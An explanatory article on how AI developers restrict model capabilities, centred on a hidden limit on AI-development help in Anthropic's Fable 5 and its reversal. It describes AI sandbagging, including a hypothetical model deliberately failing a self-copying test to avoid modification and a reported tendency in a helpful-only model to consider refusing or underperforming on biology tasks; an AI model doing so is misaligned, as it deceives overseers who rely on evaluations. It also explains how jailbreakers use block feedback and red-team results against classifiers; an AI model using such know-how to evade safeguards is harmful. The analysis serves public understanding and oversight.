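# Disclosed limits and hidden degradation in AI models: when may a developer hold a model back?

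## How developers limit what a model can do

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, deliberately make those models worse at certain things. They do this mostly for safety, because the virology that helps one person design a vaccine could help another design a pathogen. Anthropic has also restricted its models' help with building new AI models because it worries about speeding up the whole field. Developers announce some of these limits, and a user who runs into one gets a refusal or a message. Other limits lower the quality of an answer without the user's knowledge. The question of when a developer may do this became a public dispute in June 2026, after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a limit on AI development work that users could not see.

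An engineer might ask a model why a training run across several thousand chips keeps stalling, and get a fluent, plausible answer that is not much use. The model may be unable to do better, because the problem is hard or the training data held little on the subject. The developer may have limited the model on this topic and disclosed this, in a message on the screen or in a document the engineer could have looked up. Or the developer may have limited the model and hidden the fact. The answer could be identical in all three cases, though the engineer would want to react quite differently to each.

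### Five places to put a limit

A developer can step in at five points between collecting the training text and delivering the answer.

The earliest point at which a developer can limit a model is in choosing its training text. A language model picks up most of its knowledge in pretraining, a long first phase in which it learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of documents, and a developer can remove some of those documents. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Anthropic did this for material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The team scored every document with a classifier, here a small language model trained to tell harmful text from harmless. They discarded everything above a threshold and trained new models from scratch on the rest, which cut the models' advantage over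 random guessing on a test of hazardous knowledge by about a third. A stricter filter removes more hazardous material, but one that is too strict also starts to remove ordinary chemistry and biology. *Deep Ignorance*, a project from EleutherAI, a non-profit that releases its models for anyone to download, used a pipeline that needs less computation. About 90% of documents pass a check against a list of blocked terms, and a classifier reads only the rest, which contain two or more of those terms. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) applies filtering to individual tokens, the word fragments that a model reads.

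Users see no sign that a model's training data was filtered. The quality of its answers on the filtered subject depends on what it can piece together from related subjects. To remove the limit, the developer has to retrain the model, or at least train it further on the missing material. A vetted biosecurity lab that needs the virology therefore needs a second model, which Anthropic, in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, describes as prohibitively expensive for the largest models.

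Unlearning starts from a finished model and tries to remove particular knowledge by further training. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to keep the word for a strict sense. Let D be the training data and F the part that the model should forget. Unlearning succeeds if the result is indistinguishable, within a stated tolerance, from a model trained from scratch on D without F. Training involves chance, so the comparison is between distributions of models:

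Dist(L(Θ′), L(Θ_R)) ≤ τ

Here Θ′ is the unlearned model, Θ_R is the retrained model, L is the distribution each procedure yields, Dist measures the distance between the two distributions, and τ is the tolerance.

Much of what researchers call unlearning has a looser aim than removing knowledge from a model. Yoon and colleagues distinguish methods that make particular outputs less likely from methods that overwrite one fact with another. Other methods in their classification scramble the model's internal representations of a topic, so that its answers become confused or uninformative, or train the model to reply "I don't know". These differences matter to the engineer with the stalled training run. A scrambled model gives the kind of weak answer that engineer received, without a refusal to signal the limit, and a model trained to say "I don't know" may still contain the fact.

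A developer can reverse the removal of a capability by restoring the earlier weights, but fine-tuning may be enough. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which fine-tuning on a few examples quickly restored the lost capability. Anyone else who has the weights could do the same. A survey, *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), adds that tests of the model alone cannot establish removal if the product also stores information outside the model or receives later updates.

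Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests but doesn't remove the knowledge it would need to answer them. The user normally sees an explicit refusal. The developer can reverse this by serving a version without that training, and it may already have one. Companies measure dangerous abilities on a "helpful-only" model, a version with the refusals removed, because a refusal could otherwise be mistaken for a lack of ability. Anthropic had such a version of the model underlying Fable 5 and gave it to the biologists and chemists who tested it for weapons-related knowledge.

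A safeguard classifier is a separate model that reads requests or answers and triggers a restriction when it detects a listed topic. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the ones the company developed against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals. When a classifier triggers a restriction, the developer can block the request or fall back, which means handing it to a weaker model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, the document that describes the model's tests, risks and safeguards, the phone, desktop and web apps pass a flagged request to the older Claude Opus 4.8 and show the user which model answered. Programmers who call the model from their own software have the request blocked and are told the category of refusal, unless they have opted into the fallback.

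None of this changes the model's weights. Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered to a small group of vetted partners with the relevant safeguards lifted. The developer can therefore switch a classifier off for one customer and leave it on for another. It can also get the setting wrong in ways users can see. In the first days after release, the newsletter Understanding AI found that asking "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade (*Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*).

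The last point at which a developer can limit a model is when it answers a request. In runtime modification, the developer changes how the model behaves on that particular request. It can alter the prompt, so that the model receives instructions the user did not write. It can add a steering vector, a pattern of numbers that shifts the model's internal activations towards or away from some behaviour. Or it can switch on a small set of extra weights trained for the purpose. The user sees an ordinary-looking answer from the model they asked for. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about language models, preserved the original wording of the Fable 5 system card, in which Anthropic listed all three methods as ways of applying its hidden limit. Developers can reverse such changes quickly, and Anthropic replaced the hidden limit with a visible fallback within days.

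| Where the limit sits | What changes | What the user sees | How the developer reverses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data filtering | The text the model learns from | Thin or mistaken answers, no message | New or further training; slow and costly |
| Unlearning | The weights of a finished model | Vague or wrong answers, or "I don't know" | Earlier weights, or often a little fine-tuning |
| Refusal training | The weights, so that the model declines | A refusal | A version without that training |
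| Safeguard classifier | Nothing in the model; a second model screens the traffic | A block or a weaker model's answer, normally with a message | A change of settings, even for one customer |
| Runtime modification | The prompt, the activations or a small set of added weights | An ordinary-looking answer, unless the developer adds a message | A change of settings |

The third column describes developers' habits more than technical facts. A developer could attach a message to an answer it has modified at runtime, or run a fallback without mentioning it. With the last two kinds, choosing a mechanism doesn't settle whether users are told about the limit.

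The rows are also less distinct than they look. Roland and colleagues, working at the research company AE Studio and at Anthropic, tried to combine the thoroughness of filtering with the convenience of a switch. They added small modules to every layer of a network, one for each sensitive subject. The general network and the virology module processed virology text together during training, but each training step on that text always updated the module and only sometimes updated the general network. As a result, most of the virology knowledge ended up in the module, and deleting it afterwards removed the capability about as well as filtering would have. With four subjects, one training run gives sixteen possible configurations. The largest model they tried had 5 billion parameters, and Anthropic has not applied the method to any production model and is not sure that it ever will. If it did,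 "the model lacks the ability" and "the developer is withholding the ability" would differ by one setting, and a user of the reduced version could not tell the difference.

### Telling the public and telling the user

People who argue about whether a developer disclosed a limit often use "disclosed" in two different senses. A published policy is a general statement, for example in a system card, that the developer restricts a kind of request. A per-request notice is a message to a user that the developer restricted that particular request. A developer can provide both, either one alone, or neither.

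| | Per-request notice | No per-request notice |
|---|---|---|
| **Published policy** | Fable 5 passes a hacking request to Opus 4.8, and the app names the model that answered | Fable 5, as first released, gave weaker help with AI development; only the system card disclosed it |
| **No published policy** | A chatbot declines a question on a topic that no public document lists | A developer filters a topic out of its training data and tells nobody |

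Examples for the bottom right are hard to confirm. Stella Biderman, who leads EleutherAI, told Fortune (2025) that the big companies may well be filtering their data but outsiders can't know: "They are incredibly secretive, and don’t really tell you anything." She acknowledged that OpenAI had given hints. In the documentation for an open-weight model, OpenAI wrote that it had filtered harmful content out of the pretraining data, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge. Because OpenAI disclosed this filtering, the model belongs one row up.

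Disclosure in a policy reaches people before they use the product, so a customer can decide against it and a critic can object. Both happened with Fable 5. The hidden limit was disclosed on page 13 of a system card that ran, by Willison's count, to 319 pages, and researchers found it almost at once. But an engineer cannot tell from a policy whether yesterday's poor answer was one of the restricted ones. If a message marks the answer as restricted, the engineer can discount it and ask elsewhere. In the bottom left, where the user gets a message but there is no policy behind it, people know that they have reached a limit but cannot find out what else it covers.

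Most of the argument since June 2026 has been over the top right, where two terms that sound like opposites both apply. A disclosed restriction is a limit on a model's abilities or answers that the developer chose and announced. Covert degradation is when the developer deliberately lowers answer quality without telling the affected user. The first version of the Fable 5 limit was both, which is one reason its defenders and critics could each describe it accurately and still disagree.

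That cell also contains quite different cases. The Fable 5 limit applied to particular requests that Anthropic's safeguards had flagged, so Anthropic could have told the user and chose not to. OpenAI's filtered model doesn't detect biosecurity questions. It just gives thin answers to them, and OpenAI itself could not easily tell which answers the filter had made worse. Anthropic has since announced a limit that resembles OpenAI's in this respect. While training Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, it held back gains in certain research skills that could speed up AI development, such as improving model architectures and optimising the low-level code that runs on AI chips. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that performance in those areas is roughly level with the company's Opus 5.5. Requiring notice on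 every request makes sense for a classifier, but when a limit is built into the weights, about the most a developer can offer is a precise policy.

### Sandbagging and the developer's intent

Besides users, a developer might mislead regulators, outside testers and its own safety staff about what a model can do. These groups all rely on evaluations, and scores can be deliberately lowered. Strategic underperformance on an evaluation is called sandbagging.

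In this definition, "strategic" means that whoever causes the poor result expects to benefit from it, which excludes accidents. "Underperformance" means that the model performs significantly below its ability, meaning the best result anyone can get from it with current prompting and fine-tuning methods. The evaluation must test what the model can do, such as whether it could break into a data centre, and not what it would do if given the chance. Weak answers in everyday use don't count, so Fable 5's hidden limit, which Anthropic aimed at customers, was covert degradation and not, on the face of it, sandbagging. In practice the two can overlap, because researchers who benchmark the public product are customers too. Understanding AI reported that critics of the limit worried academics would unknowingly measure a weakened model.

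In developer sandbagging, a developer deliberately makes a model do badly on a test of its abilities. Suppose a regulator will keep a model off the market if it is too good at changing people's political opinions, and the developer knows which test the regulator uses. The developer fine-tunes the model to do badly on that test, gets approval and sells the model to political campaigns. Volkswagen did much the same with diesel engines that cut their emissions only during tests. Developer sandbagging makes misuse more likely because the developer sells a model with a dangerous ability while misrepresenting what it can do.

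An AI system can also underperform strategically on its own initiative, in which case its developer is among those deceived. For example, a model that has developed goals its developer never intended might make deliberate mistakes on a test of whether it can copy itself off the company's servers, because a high score would lead the company to modify it. The *System Card* reports faintly similar behavior in the helpful-only version of Mythos 5, which showed some tendency to consider refusing or underperforming on a small fraction of the sensitive biology tasks, though Anthropic judged that this was not enough to change its conclusions. Anthropic presumably did not want this behavior, since that version was meant to show the model's full ability. It is much less clear whether the behavior was strategic in the sense of the definition or just a residue of earlier training.

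Soon after the definition was introduced, researchers discussing it found a difficulty with the word "strategic". One developer might train a model to fail a regulator's test, while another carelessly lets transcripts of weaker models taking the same test into the training data. Both models will score badly because both have learned from bad answers. If the two developers add the same error-ridden text and everything else is equal, they end up with the same weights, whatever their reasons for including it. A technical method that examines only the model could not tell the two cases apart. So perhaps the definition should not depend on intent.

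The objection is correct about the model, and it limits any detection method. It is less persuasive as a reason to drop intent from the definition. Without that condition, every model that scored higher once somebody found a better way to prompt it would count as having sandbagged. It also matters a great deal whether a developer's last results were low by accident, both for a regulator deciding whether to believe the next ones and for legal responsibility.

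The purpose of the training limit on Fable 5.2 is disputed. Anthropic said the limit was meant to avoid accelerating AI development. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought it plausible that Anthropic had weakened the model to stay below a threshold in its safety policy. The threshold applies to models that double the pace of Anthropic's own research, and the company estimated that the new model multiplied that pace by 1.88, with a range from 1.62 to 2.28. An earlier version, which the outside evaluator METR tested, was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released.

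This is speculation, and one fact counts against it. The day after the release, Anthropic stated in a filing for investors that it had met the threshold anyway, because of what it expected from future models. A company that had weakened a product to avoid the threshold would have had little reason to say so. Studying the model could not settle the matter, because the weights would be the same whether Anthropic wanted to slow the field down or stay under its own threshold. Settling it would take evidence of when the company decided on the limit, what reason its staff recorded, and what it told METR about the difference between the two versions.

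The same holds for the engineer's weak answer. Testing the model can show that a limit works badly, whatever the motive for it, if it catches "What is protein?" or misses real weapons questions. But better testing will not show whether the developer meant the answer to be weak, or whether its published account of the limit was honest. Those questions are about the company's conduct, and the company holds most of the evidence.

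## Claude Fable 5's hidden limit on AI development work

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. The two models share the same weights, and Anthropic's launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), explains that they have separate names because their safeguards differ. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which lacks the cybersecurity safeguards, to members of Project Glasswing, a group of organisations that defend widely used software, and released Fable 5 to everyone else. In April it had kept an earlier model of the same class, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic needed the new safeguards before it could release a model of this class to the public.

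### Three announced safeguards and a fourth

In the launch post, Anthropic announced safeguards on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers to give it Claude's abilities). Claude Opus 4.8 would answer flagged requests instead, and users would "be informed whenever this occurs". Anthropic set the classifiers that flag requests to be cautious, so for the time being they would catch most requests about biology and chemistry, including harmless ones. Anthropic said the safeguards would affect under 5% of sessions overall.

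Some kinds of work trigger the safeguards far more often than that. In Anthropic's system card, Mythos 5 scored 88% and Fable 5 scored 84.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of programming tasks at a command line. In 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts, a safeguard stopped it and Opus 4.8 took over. Because these fallbacks are visible, anyone who runs the test can count them and see that they probably explain Fable 5's lower score.

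Anthropic described a fourth safeguard in section 1.5 of the system card. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, copied out the original text, which Anthropic has since replaced. The safeguard covered requests "targeting frontier LLM development", LLM being short for large language model. Anthropic gave three examples:

- pretraining pipelines, the systems that prepare text and feed it to a model
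- distributed training infrastructure, which spreads a training run over many chips
- the design of machine-learning accelerators, the chips themselves

The engineer whose training run kept stalling across several thousand chips was asking about distributed training, so the limit could well have applied.

Users would not see this safeguard at work. Fable 5 would still answer, but less effectively. Anthropic gave a modified prompt, steering vectors and added weights as examples of the methods it would use. It did not explain in this passage which method it would use on which requests, or how much worse the answers would be.

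Anthropic originally wrote that Fable 5 "will not fall back to a different model", but several news reports got this wrong. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* described Fable 5 as quietly rerouting requests to a lesser model. Mint's *Anthropic apologises for hidden safeguards in Mythos-based Fable 5 model* and Futurism's *Anthropic Was So Concerned About Its New Mythos-Based Model's Power* gave similar accounts. Under the policy Anthropic described, the engineer would have received an impaired Fable 5 of unstated quality, and the customer would presumably have paid Fable 5's price for it. A secret switch to Opus 4.8 would have given the engineer the full performance of a slightly older model whose strengths are well known.

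Anthropic expected the limit to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Nearly all customers would never encounter it, but its effect on the rest is harder to estimate. If those organisations each sent an average amount of traffic, they would account for less than 0.1% of the total, and the limit would have affected at least 30% of their traffic. Companies that train large models probably use Claude much more than the average customer, so the actual share would be lower, perhaps much lower.

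Anthropic justified the limit by saying that recent models can accelerate their own development. Futurism noted that, a few days before the launch, Anthropic had published a report on AI that builds itself. Anthropic's terms of service already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and the company wrote that enforcing this rule through safeguards would avoid helping the people most willing to break it.

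The launch post omits the fourth safeguard. Anthropic introduced its list with "Below we discuss each of Fable 5’s new safeguards in turn", but discussed only three, followed by a new policy of keeping customers' data for 30 days. Lack of space therefore doesn't explain the omission very well. Anthropic did refer readers to the system card for its wider set of safeguards.

The promise to inform users was literally true, since it applied to fallbacks and the hidden limit involved no fallback. For the same reason, a session with weakened answers could have counted among the 95% or more without a fallback. Anthropic wrote that Fable 5 performs "effectively the same" as Mythos 5 in those sessions. That claim is reasonably accurate as an average, since the limit affected only 0.03% of traffic, but it would have been false for the engineer.

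### From discovery to apology

Someone on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, quoted the passage within an hour of a thread about the system card opening. Willison found the passage the next day through a post by Jonathon Ready, and Fortune (2026) covered it the same day. Many AI researchers objected, especially to the secrecy.

These people learned about the limit from a document, and it is much less clear that anyone detected it in use. In a post that Futurism quotes, the research firm SemiAnalysis complained that the model was already filtering the firm's work on GPU inference (running finished models on graphics chips). This is weak evidence, because the firm could have run into one of the visible classifiers, and Anthropic did not include inference in its examples of targeted work. The quoted post also lacks a comparison that would reveal a hidden loss of quality.

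Late on Wednesday 10 June, Anthropic agreed to make the limit visible. Maxwell Zeff of WIRED broke the news, with a statement from the company: "We made the wrong tradeoff and we apologize for not getting the balance right." *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) also quotes a longer post from ClaudeDevs, Anthropic's developer account on X. Starting that week, flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 every time, as they already did for cybersecurity and biology. Programmers calling the model from their own software would get a reason for each refusal. Anthropic said it had chosen a hidden safeguard because people can probe a visible one, whereas it could target a hidden one more narrowly and release it sooner.

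Anthropic apologised for hiding the limit but kept it. According to Mint, the company also gave the press a different reason for the limit, saying that the safeguards addressed national security and would help keep foreign adversaries from getting ahead of the United States in developing frontier chips and language models. That reason does not appear in the passage that Willison copied or in the one that replaced it.

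Anthropic recorded the change in a revised system card on 11 June, so the hidden version was probably in service for about two days. On 12 June the company suspended access to both models after a US export control directive, and it later restored Fable 5. It added a notice of the suspension to the top of the launch post, and that version still listed three subjects.

### How Anthropic rewrote the system card

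The revised PDF still has 9 June 2026 on its cover, but Anthropic added a changelog on the second page, with entries for 11 June and 25 June. Most of the 11 June entries are small corrections, such as a change to American spelling. In the longest, Anthropic explains that it had updated its safeguards on frontier LLM development and edited three sections to match. The main differences are in section 1.5.

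| | Original text | Text from 11 June |
|---|---|---|
| What happens to a flagged request | Fable 5 answers less effectively | Opus 4.8 answers, or the system blocks the request |
| What the user learns | Nothing | Which model answered, or the reason for the refusal |
| Examples of targeted work | Pretraining pipelines, distributed training infrastructure, accelerator design | The same three |
| Expected reach | About 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations | No estimate |
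| Work that should be unaffected | The vast majority of coding work | The vast majority of AI development or research |
| Stated concern | Models accelerating their own development | Accelerating other developers, whose safeguards may be weaker |

Anthropic had said that hidden safeguards could be narrow, with very few false positives. A visible replacement has to be more robust because people can probe it, and it may well catch more requests. The old figures therefore don't apply to the replacement, and Anthropic gave no new ones.

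Meanwhile, Anthropic's assurance became much stronger. It initially said the limit would not affect "the vast majority of coding work", which could be true even if the limit affected a large part of AI research, because very few people who write code are building frontier models. A second Fortune article reports that Anthropic extended the claim to "coding and ML work". In the revised card, Anthropic applied it to the vast majority of AI development and research, which was what the critics cared about. This may be true, but section 1.5 has no number to support it.

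Anthropic explained its reasons more fully by referring to a Risk Report it had published in February 2026, four months before the release. In that report, it had worried that it could help other developers build systems as risky as its own without comparable safeguards. Anthropic added that it remained uncertain how severe these risks were.

The revised card is a poor record of what it replaced. According to the changelog, the safeguards are "no longer different in nature" from Fable 5's others, and according to section 7.6, the first version of the safeguards modified Claude's capabilities at runtime. But neither the changelog nor any of the three edited sections includes the fact that users could not see that first version. The changelog links to a ClaudeDevs post, but someone with only the PDF would have trouble working out what the dispute had been about.

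Anthropic also deleted a footnote from section 2.4.3.1, which covers the risk that Claude might undermine the research of another leading AI developer that uses it, to pursue its own goals. Anthropic considers this risk small partly because the limit on AI development work gives such companies less incentive to use Fable 5 for important research. The footnote concerned the alignment properties of models with the earlier safeguards, meaning how far they behave as intended. The changelog describes the footnote as no longer relevant and does not reproduce it.

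The hidden limit caused Claude to give other developers worse research help without telling them. Anthropic probably thought a footnote was necessary because, from the outside, this would look much like the sabotage discussed in section 2.4.3.1, even though Anthropic had ordered it.

### Apparent distress in early prototypes

The most detailed account of how the hidden limit affected the model is in the system card's chapter on model welfare, the question of whether an AI model might have experiences or preferences that deserve consideration. In section 7.6, Anthropic reports that early prototypes of the limit caused repeated reasoning failures in Mythos 5, which led to apparent distress. It compares the behaviour to "answer thrashing", a pattern it had documented in Mythos Preview, in which a model sets out to write one answer and keeps writing another. Anthropic describes the affected copies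 of the model as deployed but does not say who was using them.

Anthropic then monitored apparent distress by looking for outward signs and by using probes, which are detectors that read a model's internal activations. The version of the safeguard it launched did not increase apparent distress compared with the model without it. Section 7.6 has no figures for this result, and the result doesn't show that the reasoning failures had stopped, since they may only have become milder or less frequent. The prototypes do show that weakening a model at runtime can disrupt its reasoning as well as make its final answer less useful.

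Anthropic also considered whether the safeguard went against the model's preferences. It gave Claude models internal documents about the safeguard and interviewed them, manually and automatically. Mythos 5 raised various concerns, and Anthropic reports that it had resolved the central ones by launch but does not list them. Mythos 5 preferred the visible replacement to the original but still had some concerns about the replacement. How much weight these preferences deserve is uncertain, since Anthropic also found Mythos 5 unusually sceptical of its own self-reports. But the interviews show that Anthropic had a detailed written explanation of the safeguard before launch and shared more of it with the model than with customers.

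### How the visible version works

Under the revised policy, the engineer's request is treated like one about hacking. The engineer gets a labelled answer from Opus 4.8 in the apps and, by default, a refusal through the API, the interface for programmers. In some other Claude interfaces, the fallback to Opus 4.8 is automatic and customers can't turn it off, but the system records each fallback.

Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, its documentation for programmers, says that a refused request returns a response marked as a refusal, with a category and a short explanation. For AI development work the category is "frontier_llm", which Anthropic defines as requests that "could assist the development of competing AI models". Anthropic warns that harmless machine-learning work can also trigger this category. The definition is about competition, which Anthropic's commercial terms restrict, whereas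 in the system card Anthropic wrote about the pace of AI development.

The notice is less conspicuous when a conversation has already fallen back to another model. For about an hour afterward, the API can send later requests in that conversation straight to the fallback model without trying Fable 5 first. Opus 4.8 may therefore answer an innocuous follow-up question that no classifier has flagged. The response still names Opus 4.8 as the model, but it lacks the marker that shows where one model took over from another. Software that checks only for that marker would miss the substitution.

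The visible limit stayed in place after the dispute. Anthropic later added kernel development (writing low-level code for AI chips) to the examples of restricted work on its help page. In June, Anthropic did not charge for refusals that came before any output. By November, it was charging for such refusals in the "frontier_llm" category, to discourage large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. The charge also applies when the classifier flags a harmless request by mistake, but Anthropic justified its choice of categories by the low volumes of false positives it had measured as of September.

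The first version of the limit is at the top right of the opening section's grid only because of that one passage in the system card. A customer who relied on the launch post would have put all of Fable 5's new safeguards at the top left, where users get both a policy and a notice. The second version does belong there. The engineer still can't get Fable 5's help with the stalled training run, but can now see that Opus 4.8 wrote the answer, or that the request was refused, and can decide whether to try another company's model.

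## The case for silent safeguards under a published policy

The argument for silent safeguards is that a developer should publish which kinds of request it restricts but need not tell each user when a restriction applies. Such notices would help honest users a little, but people trying to get around the safeguard would learn from them which attempts had failed. Anthropic had a reason of this kind for hiding Fable 5's limit on AI development work, though it apologised for doing so, and other developers act on similar reasons.

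### Users who ignore the terms of service

Anthropic's rule against using Claude to build competing models restrains only people who intend to follow it. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, held over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, although Anthropic does not sell access in China. Banning accounts achieved little because the resellers who supplied them replaced each banned account with another, and one reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

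Those labs mostly wanted Claude's answers as training data rather than its help with engineering. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes cases of both. Alibaba harvested answers on a huge scale, and it also used Claude to develop its internal infrastructure for building models and to advance its research on model architectures. That engineering and research work is close to what the engineer with the stalled training run was doing, but a contract was not going to stop Alibaba. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to another pool.

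The argument also depends on there being a harm worth preventing. In section 6.1 of its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic listed several ways it might speed up less careful developers: they could distil its models, copy its ideas after a leak or by studying its products, or benefit from the money and chips its success draws into the field. The list did not include direct research help from Claude, a concern Anthropic added only in June.

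Anthropic also conceded in February that it "isn't obvious" whether faster AI development raises or lowers risk overall. Speed leaves less time for safety research and regulation, but it might preserve democracies' lead over authoritarian states. Helping careless developers is easier to call harmful, but the limit applied to a kind of request, whoever sent it, so it would have slowed careful developers too.

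### What a visible block gives away

A visible safeguard shows someone trying to disguise a forbidden request whether each attempt was blocked. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), an essay posted the day after the release, points out that many automated jailbreaking methods depend on this feedback, because they use the result of each attempt to guide the next. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had recently published one such method, boundary-point jailbreaking, which worked against Anthropic's classifiers. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, calls the visible notice an "oracle" on what triggers the classifier.

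A slightly worse answer is much harder to learn from. Suppose an unrestricted answer passes some test with probability p and a weakened one with probability q. An attacker who wants to tell the two apart, with a 5% rate of false alarms and an 80% chance of noticing a real difference, needs roughly this many tries of each:

n ≈ 7.8 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

If the weakened model passes a test 20% of the time and the unrestricted one passes 60% of the time, a user needs about 20 tries to tell which one they have. If the unrestricted model passes only 30% of the time, the user needs nearly 300. With a visible block, the user would know after one request. Heavy repetition also makes an account easier for the developer to spot.

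The gap p − q in the formula measures both how hard the limit is to notice and how much protection it gives. A reader commenting on the essay objected that if Fable 5's best work is barely better than its weakened work, the attacker can't tell them apart but hasn't lost much either. The best reply is that small losses add up. A lab that got slightly worse advice on every decision in a six-month project could fall well behind without any single answer looking suspicious.

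Whether a well-resourced lab would notice the degradation depends on its budget and how easily it can grade an answer. According to Anthropic's September account, one lab sent over 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique, to find out which would make Claude reveal its reasoning. Most failed, and the lab used the successful ones in a larger campaign. Repeating each of those tests 300 times would have taken 3.6 million requests, and Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. Volume alone would therefore not have stopped a lab of that size, but the difficulty of grading might have, since the only sure way to check advice about a training run on thousands of chips is to try it at that scale.

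Hiding a block helps only when a blocked attempt looks the same as a successful one. Silence would be useless against the lab behind the 12,000 requests, because the lab could see whether Claude's reasoning had appeared.

Readers of the essay disagreed about how easily a state-backed team could recognize weakened answers. One thought it would take the team a few hours. Another doubted this, because the team would never have seen the unrestricted model do AI research and so would have nothing to compare the answers with. That is less reassuring than it sounds, since anyone could see how good Fable 5 was at other difficult programming. Publishing the policy also helped such a team, so a company that cared only about security would not have done it. A lab that had read section 1.5 of the system card knew that a mediocre answer about chip design might be a weakened one.

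### Countermeasures against distillation

Developers had reasoned similarly about distillation but had published much less. On 12 February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) disclosed that the company uses "real-time proactive defenses that can degrade student model performance". A student is a model trained on another model's answers. Google did not explain how these defences work, what triggers them or whether it tells affected users. It described one campaign that used over 100,000 prompts to try to make its Gemini model write out its full reasoning. Google's systems recognised the campaign in real time and protected the reasoning.

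Eleven days later Anthropic wrote that it was developing safeguards to make Claude's answers less useful for illicit distillation "without degrading the experience for legitimate customers". It did not explain how they would work either. That promise may be hard to keep. Helen Toner, who directs a policy research centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board, noted in her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that OpenAI had also reported such attacks. She warned that many of the measures companies might take would probably flag legitimate activity too.

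At the end of March, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its tool for programmers. alex000kim (2026), a developer who read the code, found a setting that makes Anthropic's servers add decoy tool definitions to the model's prompt without showing the user. Anyone recording the traffic to train a rival model would then collect data that included the decoys. Anthropic's February sentence about safeguards was broad enough to cover this practice, but nobody could have predicted the practice from it.

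| Countermeasure | What the developer published | What an affected user learns |
|---|---|---|
| Google's real-time defences | That they exist and can harm a student model | Not stated |
| Anthropic's output safeguards, February 2026 | Their aim | Not stated |
| Decoy tools in Claude Code | Nothing specific before the leak | Nothing |
| Fable 5's distillation classifier | The topic and the fallback | Which model answered, or the reason for a refusal |
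| Summaries in place of Claude's full reasoning | The measure and its purpose | A summary appears instead of the reasoning |

Anthropic was disclosing more by September. It described how it blocks requests, bans accounts and checks identities, and how it stops new API accounts from editing the earlier parts of a conversation to draw out Claude's reasoning. It did not include the decoys in its list of countermeasures.

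These measures are a weaker precedent for the hidden limit than they first appear, because a developer can make an answer less useful as training data without making it less useful to the reader. Fable 5's limit made the answer itself less helpful, so a mistake would have harmed an innocent engineer more. However, section 1.5 gave the restricted topic, examples of the methods and an estimate of the traffic affected, whereas Google's sentence gave customers almost nothing to base a decision on. If publishing a policy is to be enough, the policy has to be about as informative as section 1.5, and customers have to be able to find it.

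### Why biology and cybersecurity were visible

If silence is safer, Anthropic seems to have used it for the wrong risk. It told users about blocks on biology but hid the ones on AI development. Yet it was unsure how serious the risks from faster AI development were, while it treated Mythos 5 as able to help people with basic technical training make known biological or chemical weapons. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* raises this puzzle in a footnote and suggests that Fable 5 could just as well have pretended to search for security flaws and reported finding little.

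In its June statement, which Mowshowitz quotes in full, Anthropic explained the silence by saying that visible safeguards "have to be robust, which takes time to get right". By that reasoning, silence is a stopgap until a visible safeguard is ready. This claim is much weaker than saying silence is safer in general, and it gives the developer a reason to set an end date.

Two other explanations are plausible, though Anthropic's statement mentions neither. One is that its biology classifier was catching most biology questions, including harmless ones, and secretly worsening the answers given to thousands of students and doctors would have been very hard to defend. A limit that affects 0.03% of traffic is easier to defend. The other is that a somewhat worse answer about a pathogen may still be far too helpful, so the developer needs to block it outright, whereas a somewhat worse answer about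 a training run does slow a competitor down.

### How the visible cyber safeguards held up

Section 3.3 of the system card covers attempts to break Fable 5's cyber safeguards, which are all visible to the user when they act. Anthropic expected the safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, though it did not think they were perfect. Most of the testing used a set of hacking tasks that Anthropic built. Its older Opus 4.6 and 4.7 models could usually complete these tasks, so a failure by Fable 5 would reflect the safeguards and not a lack of skill.

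The UK AI Security Institute got furthest against the final version. Within a few hours, its testers got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it through several steps of a longer attack, but could not reliably get it to finish one. They were still working on this at release. The institute cautioned that it had adapted its methods in a hurry, so these times do not show how strong the safeguards are compared with others.

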